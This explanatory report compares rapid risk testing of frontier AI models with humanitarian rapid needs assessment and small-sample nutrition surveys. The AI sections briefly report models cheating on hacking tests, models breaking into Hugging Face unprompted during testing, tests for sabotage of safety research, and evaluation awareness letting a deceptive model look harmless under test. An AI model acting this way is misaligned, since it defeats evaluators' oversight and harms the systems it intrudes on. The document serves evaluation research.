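# Assessing the Risks of a New Frontier AI Model Within Days: Lessons from Humanitarian Rapid Assessment

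## What an assessment within days has to decide

In a rapid risk assessment, people judge within days, and from incomplete evidence, how dangerous an AI model is. They expect to revise their judgement, but it guides a first decision. The practice matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available when they appear. A new one may be able to help a user break into computer networks or work towards a biological weapon. Its developers cannot tell this from how they built it, so they have to test it. The company's staff, and sometimes governments and outside testers, get between a day and a few weeks to do so.

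Thorough testing takes longer. In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, published its testing times in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The lightest tier, automated testing, takes a few days to run and one to two weeks in total, including the time staff spend checking and writing up the results. Tests that need manual work take one to two weeks to run. The deepest tier, in which experts probe the model at length and human volunteers may take part in trials, takes several weeks. AISI saves some time by writing its tests and drafting its reports before the model arrives.

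Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the access window, the period in which outside evaluators can use a model before its release, has shrunk from weeks to days for some of them. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and hit its usage cap before they can finish a large test. By AISI's figures, a tester with five days can run the lightest tier but will struggle to check the results properly.

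Only a handful of organisations do this work. The companies' own teams test first and usually see the most. AISI has tested models since soon after it started in November 2023, then called the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. AISI's publications list includes a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent research group, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Apollo Research specialises in whether a model can deceive people and escape their control. The independent groups depend on the companies for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their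 good side."

### The decisions, and which of them can be taken back

A quick assessment can inform several decisions, and they differ a good deal in how easily anyone can undo them.

| Decision | Can the decision-maker undo it? |
|---|---|
| Let staff use the model inside the company | Yes, by switching it off, though any harm it has done by then remains |
| Release it through the company's own servers | Mostly: the company can withdraw it or tighten its limits, but cannot recall what users have already obtained |
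| Release it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download | No: copies stay in circulation |
| Restrict access to chosen users, or add safeguards | Yes: the company can loosen the limits later, at the price of delay |
| Warn defenders, such as the people who protect networks | In part: a correction can follow, but a false alarm has cost them attention |
| Order deeper tests | Yes: the cost is time and money |

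So the same evidence can be good enough for one row and far too weak for another. Three days of clean results might justify a limited release that the company watches closely, but they would be a poor reason to publish the weights.

Internal use may be less forgiving of mistakes than it looks in the table. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during safety testing and without a human directing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while only the company is using it, often long before release. The company can switch off such a model, but it must first notice the problem.

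Companies also make release decisions when their tests are inconclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was a middle option between withholding the models and releasing them unchanged. Inconclusive results are probably the most common situation for an assessor with little time, which makes the table's rows on reversible decisions more useful than they look.

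### What the tests measure

Testers check three different things about a model. For hacking, a capability test checks whether the model can break into a practice network when someone has removed its refusals and given it good tools. A safeguard test checks whether the public version, with its guardrails on, will do the same for a stranger who disguises the request. A behaviour test checks whether the model, while doing ordinary office work, will use a password it comes across but should not use.

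The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, described the capability and safeguard tests in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Testers run capability tests when the model is strongest, usually after its developers have trained it to follow instructions and before they add guardrails. They do this to find the upper limit of a harmful ability and learn which protections the model needs. They still assume a particular kind of attacker, such as someone who has stolen the weights but lacks the computing power to retrain the model much. Testers run safeguard tests after the protections are in place, and the results inform the decision to release the model. Developers need to repeat the safeguard tests whenever they retrain the model or give it a new tool.

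Behaviour tests assess propensity, the likelihood that a model will use an ability it has. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats propensity separately from capability because estimating the likelihood of harm requires both. AISI, for example, tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research if they had the chance. One weakness of these tests is that a model may be able to tell it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research points out that a model that has this awareness and is capable of deception could look harmless in a test and act differently afterwards.

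Which test matters most depends on the decision. For an open-weight release, capability is the main concern. A good safeguard result offers little reassurance because anyone with the parameters can try to train the guardrails away. For internal use, the model's behaviour matters more than it would for a chatbot, because employees may work with a version that has few guardrails and has access to company systems.

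The most direct evidence of danger from misuse comes from an uplift study, a controlled trial in which one group of people works with the model and another has only a tool such as web search. These trials need recruitment, careful design and a lot of time, so an assessor with a few days will rarely have one and has to use automated tests instead. AISI advised against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

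### Why weak elicitation makes a model look safe

Testers have to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. AISI lists methods including rewording the prompts, adjusting the settings that control how varied the output is, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it handle files, use the internet or try again after an error. *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits Apollo Research with the observation that models often succeed with this kind of help at tasks they fail when given only a question and no tools. The paper concludes that a statement about capability that leaves out the elicitation describes the test set-up rather than the model.

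Computing budget is the best-measured part of elicitation. Testers count it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and usually stop a run at a set cap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six frontier models on five sets of difficult tasks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with caps ten to a thousand times higher than usual. They gave each model five runs at every task under each of two kinds of feedback, and let it submit answers repeatedly. They also drew on AISI's earlier results in hacking. On several task sets, scores kept rising well past the usual caps, and newer models generally got further with the larger budgets than older ones. A cap that was fair to last year's model may therefore hide more of what this year's model can do.

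A model's token budget can greatly change its measured hacking ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It estimated a time horizon for the current frontier of roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. A company that had set its danger threshold at 8 hours would have passed such a model on the smaller budget and flagged it on the larger. The budget affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network, about 20 hours' work for a human expert, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

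A low score sometimes reflects a real limit in what the model can do. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and extra computing barely raised it. Assessors can distinguish a real limit from too small a budget fairly easily by checking whether the score was still climbing when the run stopped. If it was, AISI treats the result as a lower bound. A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat stretch can also come from a time limit or from poor handling of the model's memory during a long run.

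An assessment done within days leaves less time for elicitation, and poor elicitation mostly makes a model look safer than it is. Because this error is mostly in one direction, it would not tend to cancel out over many tests, as ordinary small-sample error would.

### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a dangerous case that the test passes as safe, and a false positive is a harmless case that it flags as dangerous. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the terms this way in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and argue that giving evaluators more access and time would reduce both errors.

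In a hypothetical test of 20 hacking tasks, a company restricts access to any model able to solve 10 or more. Model A solves 8 on a small computing budget and passes, but it would have solved 13 on a larger one, so the pass is a false negative. Model B solves 11, but only because the testers had refined their prompts on the same 20 tasks. It would solve only 7 of 20 new tasks of equal difficulty, so flagging it is a false positive. If the company lowered the threshold to 8 to catch models like A, it would still flag B and would also flag every harmless model that scores 8 or 9. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the company needs a better test to reduce both.

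Both errors have ordinary causes. A software bug can make a task unsolvable and so lower the score, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes. Unnoticed cheating raises the score, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Reading the records of individual runs can catch both problems, but this is slow, manual work, and a short deadline leaves little time for it.

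The consequences of a false positive or a false negative depend on the decision. A false positive before a release through the company's own servers means delay and lost business, but a false negative before an open-weight release cannot be undone. False negatives are also hard to exclude at any speed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. A pass after a few days is therefore best read as meaning that testers have not found a problem yet.

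Testers can save time and reuse existing evidence by comparing the new model with models they already know well. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes such relative assessments, which check, for example, whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older one. But this approach assumes that testers drew out the abilities of both models equally well, which is doubtful when they have spent months on the older model and three days on the new one.

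### Humanitarian rapid assessment as a comparison

Aid agencies have long worked under similar pressure. After an earthquake, flood or outbreak of fighting, they carry out a rapid version of a needs assessment, which is a systematic evaluation of what people require in a crisis. They start from secondary data, which is information that already existed or that others gathered, such as census figures and satellite images. They visit a limited number of places, look around, and talk to people who know the area, such as health workers and local officials. They then judge where the need is greatest and what to send first, knowing that their understanding is partly wrong. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* describes the same tension that AI testers face: responders need to know quickly where the damage is and how severe it is,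 but field assessments take time.

Nobody seems to have applied these methods to testing AI models. Writing that connects the two fields covers AI as a tool for aid workers, as in the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025). The comparison is therefore an untested analogy, and a rule that works in a flood zone may not work on a model. The analogy can be tested on three points: sampling under time pressure, staged reassessment and tolerated error.

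Sampling under time pressure means choosing what to assess when there isn't time to assess everything. A humanitarian team might reach only 15 villages out of 400, and an AI tester might have time for only a few dozen tasks out of thousands. How they choose limits what they can conclude about the rest.

Staged reassessment is a planned series of judgements, each based on more evidence than the last and able to overturn it. AISI's tiers partly do this, since a worrying result in the quick tests triggers slower, deeper ones. But a false negative in the quick tests doesn't trigger the deeper tests, a problem AISI listed as an open question. A second assessment on a fixed date would avoid this problem because it would happen whatever the first one found.

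Tolerated error is the rate of false negatives and false positives that assessors accept, preferably in writing and before they see any results. Assessors have to decide this in addition to setting a threshold. AISI has said that it wants to define in advance which results count as crossing a danger line. That would settle what a score means, but not how often the verdict may be wrong or which kind of mistake is worse.

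## The United Nations joint assessment at 72 hours and two weeks

United Nations agencies and other large aid organisations agree on shared methods through the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC). Its manual *Multi-Cluster/Sector Initial Rapid Assessment (MIRA)* (2012) describes the method for the first weeks after a sudden disaster. The committee wanted a joint method because each agency tended to collect its own information, and the results were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. In a MIRA, the agencies make one assessment together across all the clusters, which are groups of agencies working in the same field, such as health, shelter or water. The UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) coordinates the work, and the country's government leads it where possible.

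The agencies produce two joint reports, and then each cluster looks more closely at its own field.

| Due after the disaster | Product | Main evidence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Preliminary Scenario Definition | Secondary data, plus any early field visits | First response plans and first appeals for money |
| Two weeks | MIRA Report | Secondary data and visits to communities | Revised appeals and broad priorities |
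| From week three | In-depth assessments, cluster by cluster | Detailed data on one field, down to households | Continuing aid, revised proposals and early recovery |

The first two products support claims about which regions, groups and kinds of aid should come first. IASC warns readers not to expect enough detail to design a local project. A MIRA Report might justify sending water engineers to one province before another, but it won't show which wells to repair.

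Both reports answer the same 20 questions, so a reader can see which answers have changed. Agencies may update the first report before the second is due, for instance if they learn of newly affected areas. The second report is due whatever the first one found, whereas AISI's tiers of AI testing do not guarantee a follow-up to every first assessment.

IASC replaced the 2012 manual with *The Multi Cluster/Sector Initial Rapid Assessment (MIRA) Manual* (2015). The revision cut the themes under which the agencies organise their findings from eight to four, although IASC's web page for the 2015 manual still lists the original eight. This section describes the 2012 procedure because it was in force when Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013.

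### The first 72 hours

Before a disaster, agencies find out who in the country can carry out an assessment, build up that capacity where it is limited, and involve the government. Within 48 hours of a disaster, OCHA provides a standard set of data, including population figures, administrative boundaries, transport routes and rivers. The first report is due about a day later, so most of it, and sometimes all of it, relies on secondary data.

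The IASC counts data as primary only if the joint team, or others using the same questionnaire, collected it in the field. All other data is secondary, including a survey a charity ran itself the day before.

Analysts compare information from before the disaster with reports from after it. After a flood, for example, they could lay a satellite image of the water over census figures to estimate how many people live in the flooded area, then look up what people lacked after earlier floods there. If they have no figure for something important, they may make an educated guess or use a substitute, such as judging how bad things are by how people are coping. They have to state their assumptions and should check important facts against at least three sources.

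This approach needs records, which a disaster can destroy. After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, according to the OECD, aid workers had little baseline data to plan with. Census figures were out of date, lost or out of reach. The agencies had to organise a Rapid Initial Needs Assessment for Haiti without being able to rely on what they already knew.

The Haiti response also exposed a longstanding failure to work together. *Nødhjælp* (Globalnyt, October 2010), a news report, listed the coordination of needs assessments among the lessons that agencies had failed to apply after a tsunami and several earthquakes. It quoted evaluators of the Haiti response, who complained that agencies still tended to recreate what already existed and then use it wrongly. MIRA followed two years later, with a common set of questions and a single coordinator.

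### Visiting communities and choosing the sites

Some earlier assessments failed because they attempted too much. IASC reports that trying to collect meaningful amounts of data from households or individuals in the first two weeks contributed significantly. MIRA teams therefore assess communities as a whole during that period. At each site they interview people who know the place, typically local leaders, and look around with a checklist. They try to interview women as well as men, because most community leaders are men and may not mention what women need.

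The method depends heavily on judgement. IASC wants experienced investigators who can appraise a situation, and advises teams to visit fewer sites and assess them well. After each visit, the team members debrief and write down what they think the priorities are and why, which captures things that did not fit the questionnaire, such as a chance conversation. The team leaders then meet to compare sites.

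Teams choose the sites by purposive sampling, which means they use their judgement to pick sites for what they can reveal. A random sample would allow an estimate for the whole area, but there is rarely time to draw one. The teams look for a cross-section of typical regions and populations. They favour places where the need seems greatest, places they can reach, and places about which little is known, particularly if no aid agency is working there yet. These criteria can conflict, since the places about which little is known are often the ones a team cannot reach. The number of sites depends on staff, time and transport, and on how varied the affected area is.

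The results apply only to the places the team chose to study. Suppose a storm hits 400 villages of equal size and destroys 80% of the houses in 50 of them and 10% in the other 350. The true loss is just under 19% of all houses. A team has time to visit 15 villages and picks 12 from the badly hit group, because the need looks greatest there. The average loss in its sample is 66%. Anyone who applied that figure to all 400 villages would order about three and a half times as much roofing as people need. Visiting more villages would not solve the problem if the team kept choosing them in the same way. To correct the figure, the team would need to know how many villages are in each group, which the assessment is partly meant to find out.

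Analysts can still use the visits to check what they concluded from secondary data. If they assumed that the wells in a valley had survived, and a team finds three villages there without drinking water, the assumption was wrong, however the team chose the villages. Similarly, if an AI tester picks the 40 tasks most likely to reveal a dangerous ability, one success can overturn the belief that the model lacks that ability, but the model's success rate on those tasks is not an estimate of its success rate on all tasks of that kind.

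### Gaps and disagreements

After collecting the evidence, the agencies meet to decide on priorities. A facilitator takes them through the 20 questions in order. For each one, they discuss the present situation, who is most at risk, and how things could develop in the most likely and worst cases. They also record what they do not know in a separate column of the framework, which helps them decide where to carry out the next assessment and what questions to include.

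Participants have to give evidence for their positions and say how confident they are. If they cannot agree, the facilitator records both views with the supporting evidence and moves on. The group can return to the question and change its conclusion if something new comes up.

That procedure takes little effort and makes it harder to hide a dispute behind vague wording, but it does not settle how much error is acceptable. IASC asks for information that is "good enough" and for openness about the limits of its accuracy. It gives no figure for how often a priority may be wrong and does not rank the possible mistakes. An agency could follow every step and still not know whether sending help to a district that does not need it is worse than missing one that does.

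### Typhoon Haiyan: the plan and what happened

Typhoon Haiyan reached the central Philippines on 8 November 2013. It killed more than 6,000 people and displaced about 4 million, according to *The State of the Humanitarian System* (2015), a review by ALNAP, a network that studies aid performance. The storm also wrecked ports and airports in the worst-hit regions, so the first supplies had to come by emergency airlift.

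*Multi-cluster Assessment Approach for Typhoon Haiyan* (2013), a planning note the organisers wrote in the days after the storm, described the 72-hour stage as still in progress and "severely hampered by lack of access". Teams had seen little outside the city of Tacloban and its surroundings. The agencies nevertheless published their first action plan and appeal four days after the typhoon, before the main field visits had begun.

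The organisers planned those visits for the week of 18 November. The visits would cover several barangays (the smallest administrative districts in the Philippines) in each municipality. A second phase of household interviews would follow.

| | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70–80% of about 100 municipalities, with about three barangays in each | 92 municipalities and 283 barangays |
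| Assessors | Six teams of two, plus agencies already in the field | Staff from more than 40 agencies |
| Helicopters | Three | Two |
| Training in the questionnaire | Yes | No, only a guidance sheet |
| Community report | 22 November under IASC's two-week rule, 27 November in the organisers' plan | 29 November |
| Household interviews | About a month after the typhoon | 3–10 December, with a report on 20 December |
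| In-depth cluster assessments | From week three, under IASC's rule | Mostly from March 2014 |

The assessors reached more places than they had hoped and finished only two days behind their own schedule. But that schedule already exceeded IASC's two-week deadline, and the report took three weeks. Interview quality probably suffered more than speed. *MIRA Multi-Cluster/Sector Initial Rapid Assessment Philippines Typhoon Haiyan* (2013) acknowledges that untrained teams might have confused terms or misunderstood the purpose of some questions. Most of their informants were barangay captains or secretaries, who often had to give their best estimate.

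The assessors chose sites in two steps. They first selected municipalities, favoring those with a higher reported share of affected people. In each municipality they then picked three reachable barangays, giving priority to the worst hit and trying to include one urban, one inland and one coastal. The first step resembles a random sample, but the second means the results can't be generalized to the wider population, because barangays behind blocked roads could not be chosen. Early reports had also exaggerated the width of the storm's path, so the sample included some places with little damage.

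The assessors warned in their summary that the barangays were not a representative sample, but they still presented many results as percentages of the population in four zones. By these figures, the storm destroyed 67% of houses on the worst-hit eastern coast, 61% in the inland zone behind it, 55% further along its path and 9% at the edges. The drop from more than half to 9% is too large to be an accident of site selection, and it fits what the assessors knew of the storm's path, but the difference between 67% and 61% means very little. On some maps, the assessors also filled in areas that no team had visited by averaging the values from nearby sites, though they asked readers to interpret these maps with care.

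The report also shows signs of haste. Its first page lists 240,377 displaced people in 1,092 evacuation centres. A later page lists 3,393,940 people in the same centres, apparently because someone copied in the total for all displaced people. A camp planner who used the second figure would have overestimated the number of people in the centres by a factor of 14.

### Whether the reports affected money and plans

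James Darcy's *Synthesis of key findings from Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluations (IAHEs)* (2016) reviews the official evaluations of three large emergencies. It reports that the evaluators of the Haiyan response concluded that the assessments came "at too general a level, and too late, to usefully inform operational planning".

Much of this was due to timing. The agencies published their main strategic plan on 10 December. The community report had come out 11 days earlier, soon enough to inform the plan, but the clusters had only a week to write their parts and were working with incomplete data. Interviewers finished the household phase on the day the plan was published. Agencies already knew most of what that phase found, and the evaluators found no evidence that it had influenced what anyone did. By 10 December, donors had allocated about 60% of the money they would give in response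 to the appeal.

The community report reassured donors and field staff that the response broadly matched the needs, but there was little sign that anyone used it to decide which places would get aid. The detailed cluster assessments of spring 2014 arrived after planning was complete. By then agencies were reluctant to change course, partly because they feared that asking donors for a major change would make their original assessment look bad. A planned reassessment is of limited use if the people who receive it feel committed to the first decision.

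Although the assessment was late, ALNAP found that the aid was timely and suited what people needed. No major outbreak of waterborne disease followed. ALNAP also notes problems with MIRA and describes the needs assessments as numerous and largely uncoordinated. The Philippines' experienced disaster agency and capable government helped a great deal. The needs were also fairly predictable, since people who have lost their homes to a typhoon need food, water and roofing. The evaluators thought highly of the first appeal, even though the agencies wrote it with hardly any field data. Little of the overall result, good or bad, can be attributed to the joint assessment, because the evaluators estimated that at least 84% of the aid flowed outside the UN-coordinated system.

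The other two emergencies Darcy reviewed were civil conflicts, and the verdicts differed. In the Central African Republic, the evaluators judged the joint assessment fairly successful. The agencies used MIRA to define the scope of their work and to inform decisions about a shared fund. Half the people surveyed thought needs assessment had made an important contribution to the response, a better rating than any other part of the planning process received. International charities and national leaders were less convinced.

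In South Sudan, some senior UN staff considered MIRA better suited to natural disasters and relied more on data that agencies had been collecting for years, particularly on food and nutrition. Besides filling in for missing field visits, this secondary data included a long series of comparable surveys that let analysts see whether malnutrition was rising or falling. For fast-moving displacement, the agencies used a different rapid assessment, which the evaluators found cumbersome and poorly followed up. The evaluators also found that agencies had consulted affected people too little. For example, the 2014 plans gave education a low priority even though affected people considered it a high one.

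Darcy concludes from the three cases that broad joint assessments do more to set overall priorities than to shape particular programmes. That is close to what IASC promised in 2012. Part of the disappointment over Haiyan seems to have arisen because agencies needed operational detail by December and had little besides the MIRA reports to get it from.

The Haiyan evaluators proposed keeping the joint assessment as a quick first look at the scale of a disaster, preferably made with the government, and following it with cluster assessments between days 15 and 45. A short strategic plan would come out at about day 20 and detailed cluster plans at day 60, when the new data was ready. Another suggestion was meant to speed up the first appeal. Because needs after sudden natural disasters differ mainly in quantity, agencies could write most of the text in advance, then add the local facts and multiply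 the number of people affected by a standard cost per person.

Darcy recommends more generally that agencies schedule assessments to fit the decisions they are meant to inform, or reschedule the decisions. Darcy also recommends that they spend no more on a joint assessment than its benefits justify.

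## Small-sample surveys in emergencies

A MIRA team picks its villages by judgement, so its results can't be generalised to other villages. Agencies that need a figure for a whole district have to sample at random, which for malnutrition surveys used to mean measuring about 900 children in most cases. In 2003 a group of statisticians and aid workers began testing whether about 200 would be enough, partly by using the data to answer a simpler question.

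### Classifying instead of estimating

Lot quality assurance sampling (LQAS) uses a small sample to classify an area as above or below a threshold, without estimating the exact rate. *Piloting LQAS in Somaliland* (Oguta, Moloney and Masese) traces the method to factories in the 1920s. Inspectors took a few items from each batch, or lot, and rejected the whole batch if too many were defective. Health workers adopted the method in the 1980s.

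Suppose a health manager wants to know what share of a district's children have had a measles vaccination. Estimating this to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, can take about 385 randomly chosen children. But the manager may only need to decide whether to send a vaccination team. If a district at 80% can wait and one at 50% needs a team, 19 children are enough to tell the two apart fairly reliably. *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition* (Olives, Pagano and colleagues, 2009) reports that surveys of health services have often used samples of that size because local managers can run them.

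The manager fixes four numbers before anyone visits a child: an upper rate (80%), a lower rate (50%), a sample size n and a threshold d. The district passes if at least d of the n children have had the vaccine. If the true rate is p and the children are a random sample from a large population, the binomial distribution gives the chance that exactly k of them have had it:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

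Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k children out of n. Both error probabilities are sums of these terms:

- False negative (a district at the lower rate passes): add P(k) from k = d to k = n, with p set to the lower rate.
- False positive (a district at the upper rate fails): add P(k) from k = 0 to k = d − 1, with p set to the upper rate.

For n = 19, the choice of d works out as follows.

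| Threshold d | A district at 50% passes | A district at 80% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18.0% | 2.3% |
| 13 | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| 14 | 3.2% | 16.3% |

Only d = 13 keeps both errors below 10%, and no threshold does so with a sample smaller than 19. At a vaccination rate of 50%, all 524,288 possible patterns of vaccinated and unvaccinated children are equally likely, and 43,796 of them (8.4%) contain 13 or more vaccinated children.

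The rule does not reliably classify districts between the two rates. A district at 65% passes 48% of the time, and one at 70%, ten points below the target, passes two times in three. Managers who forget this will think their programmes are doing better than they are. Rhoda, Fitch and colleagues found a bias of this kind in one of the versions of LQAS that trainers teach, which leads to studies that favour finding success, against the interests of the people surveyed. A sample of 19 children is also too small to give a useful estimate of the rate. If 13 of them have had the vaccine, the estimated rate is 68%, give or take about 21 points.

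### Clusters and the design effect

A simple random sample of 200 children requires a list of every child and could send teams to 200 different places. Surveyors usually use cluster sampling instead. They first draw villages, with each village's chance of selection proportional to its size, and then measure several children in each. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* (Bilukha, 2008) describes where the usual designs came from. The World Health Organization proposed 30 clusters of 7 children to measure vaccination coverage, and a design of 30 clusters of 30 followed for measuring acute malnutrition in emergencies.

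Clusters save travel but lose information. Children in one village share a harvest, a well and a clinic, so the tenth child measured there adds less than the first. To see how much less, let each measurement have variance σ², and let any two from the same village have correlation ρ, a number that expresses how similar they are. The variance of the sum of m measurements from one village is made up of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

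(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If m children were sampled independently, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and sampling in clusters loses no precision. If ρ is 1, every child in a village is the same, so 30 of them provide no more information than one. Dividing the total number of children by the design effect gives the number of independently sampled children who would provide the same amount of information.

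| Design | Children | Design effect at ρ = 0.05 | Worth in independent children at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 clusters of 30 | 900 | 2.45 | 367 | 93 |
| 33 clusters of 6 | 198 | 1.25 | 158 | 79 |
| 67 clusters of 3 | 201 | 1.10 | 183 | 126 |

At ρ = 0.05, the large survey measures 4.5 times as many children as the 33 × 6 design but yields only 2.3 times as much information. The width of a confidence interval varies inversely with the square root of the information, so the 33 × 6 survey's interval is only about one and a half times as wide. At ρ = 0.30, the 67 × 3 design is the most informative of the three, although it measures less than a quarter as many children as the large survey.

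An intracluster correlation of 0.05 is a reasonable guess for acute malnutrition. Olives and colleagues cite a review of household surveys in 46 developing countries, which found values below 0.10 in 90% of them. Things that a whole village has or lacks, such as clean water, cluster far more.

### The field test in Ethiopia

*A field test of three LQAS designs* (Deitchler, Valadez and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of the small surveys during a nutrition emergency in Siraro district, Ethiopia, in June 2003. The surveys measured global acute malnutrition, the share of children aged 6 to 59 months who are dangerously thin for their height or have swelling in both feet. Agencies often use thresholds of 10% and 15% to decide the size and type of their response.

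The sample had to grow from 19 to 198 children because surveyors had to distinguish two close rates, 10% for a district in need and 5% for one that was not a priority. They also count malnourished children rather than vaccinated ones, so a district passes when the count is low. It is classified as below 10% if 13 or fewer of the 198 children are malnourished. This rule passes a district with a 10% rate about 6% of the time and flags one with a 5% rate about 12% of the time.

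Deitchler and colleagues ran three LQAS designs alongside a standard 30 × 30 survey: 33 × 6, 67 × 3, and a sequential version of the 67 × 3 in which the team checks the count after every cluster and stops once the count is clearly high or low. The estimates of malnutrition agreed well. They were 6.7% in the 33 × 6 survey (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 10.2%), 8.2% in the 67 × 3 survey (4.3% to 12.1%) and 7.4% in the 30 × 30 survey (4.8% to 9.9%). The 33 × 6 interval was about 40% wider than the 30 × 30 interval, and the 67 × 3 interval was about 50% wider, so Deitchler and colleagues understate the difference when they call the small surveys' intervals only slightly wider.

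The classifications agreed less well. In *A field test of three LQAS designs*, the 33 × 6 survey placed Siraro below 10%, and the other two LQAS designs placed it at 10% or more. (Some copies of the abstract print "≥10%" for all three, probably by mistake, because 6.7% of 198 is about 13 children, which is within the limit for a classification below 10%.) The top of the 900-child survey's interval was just under 10%, so the two higher classifications were probably false positives.

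The small designs took substantially less time, but the test did not estimate their cost. A more serious weakness was that two designs shared data when they happened to select the same village, so some of the agreement between their estimates came from counting the same children twice. Deitchler and colleagues asked for a second test with separate samples.

### The retest in Darfur

That test took place in September and October 2005 in Fur Baranga and Habila, two areas of West Darfur, Sudan, with just over 40,000 people each. Deitchler, Deconinck and Bergeron (2008), in *Precision, time, and cost*, drew an independent sample for each design and timed the work. The table gives their results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

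| | 33 × 6 | 67 × 3 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur Baranga: malnutrition | 8.1% (3.6–12.5%) | 6.5% (3.0–9.9%) | 8.6% (6.5–10.8%) |
| Fur Baranga: LQAS verdict | 10% or more | Below 10% | None |
| Fur Baranga: team-days | 8.25 | 11.17 | 30 |
| Fur Baranga: cost | $1,232 | $1,630 | $4,606 |
| Habila: malnutrition | 4.7% (1.9–7.4%) | 8.0% (4.5–11.5%) | 6.9% (4.8–9.0%) |
| Habila: LQAS verdict | Below 10% | 10% or more | None |
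| Habila: team-days | 4.13 | 5.58 | 15 |

The small surveys took between a quarter and a little over a third of the time needed for the 30 × 30 design. In Fur Baranga, a team of three could finish one cluster of 30, four clusters of 6, or six clusters of 3 in a day. Four teams would therefore need about two days of fieldwork for the 33 × 6 design and more than a week for the 30 × 30. These were small areas, with no village in Fur Baranga more than 30 km away. If the distances had been five times as long, the 67 × 3 design would have saved much less time, needing 22 team-days compared with 30 for the 30 × 30.

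For household questions, the extra interviews added almost no precision. Whether a family in Fur Baranga had drinkable water depended so much on its village that the 30 × 30 survey had a design effect of 21, so its 900 interviews gave only about as much information as 42 independent ones. The 67 × 3 survey estimated access to drinkable water more precisely.

A pilot among displaced people in Hargeisa, Somaliland, in September 2007 found similar savings. Oguta and colleagues report that a 33 × 6 survey cost $5,600, while a 30 × 30 survey run at the same time cost $13,700. The smaller survey also took 14 fewer person-days. The malnutrition rates were close, at 9.6% and 10.3%, but other answers matched less well. For example, 43% of children in the small survey had received vitamin A, compared with 61% in the large one.

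### A dispute over false positives

In both parts of Darfur, the two small surveys gave conflicting results on whether malnutrition had reached 10%. This is worrying, because the method is meant to answer that question. All four surveys did, however, put the rate below 15%.

In *Interpreting results of cluster surveys in emergency settings*, Bilukha and Blanton (2008), who worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explain why it happens. They calculated how often the 13-child rule flags a district that is actually below 10%.

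| True malnutrition rate | Chance that the rule flags the district |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 6% | 30% |
| 7% | 52% |
| 8% | 72% |
| 9% | 86% |

Two independent surveys of a district at 7% would give different classifications about half the time. The 30 × 30 estimates were about 7% for Habila and between 8% and 9% for Fur Baranga, and the rule performs worst in this range.

Bilukha and Blanton also object to how people read the result. A count of 13 or fewer is good evidence that the rate is below 10%, but a higher count is not necessarily good evidence that it is above 10%, since 14 of 198 is only 7%. That conclusion would need a second rule, requiring a count of at least 26. Neither claim is safe when the count is from 14 to 25.

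Deitchler and colleagues accept that districts between the two rates are harder to classify, but defend the lopsided rule by arguing that missing a hungry district is worse than flagging a healthy one. Bilukha and Blanton answer that a false positive can launch a food programme costing millions, take money from other life-saving work and flood local markets with free food. The rule is sensible if a flag brings a second survey team the following week, but 14 children are a thin basis for a year of general food distribution.

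They suggest reporting how likely it is that the rate exceeds the threshold, so that officials can weigh this against other facts such as an epidemic or a failed harvest. For 17 malnourished children and a design effect of 1.2, their figure is 27.5%. This is strictly a p-value, which can be treated as a probability only if nobody knew anything about the district beforehand, but it is still more useful than a yes or a no.

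### Simulations and sequential surveys

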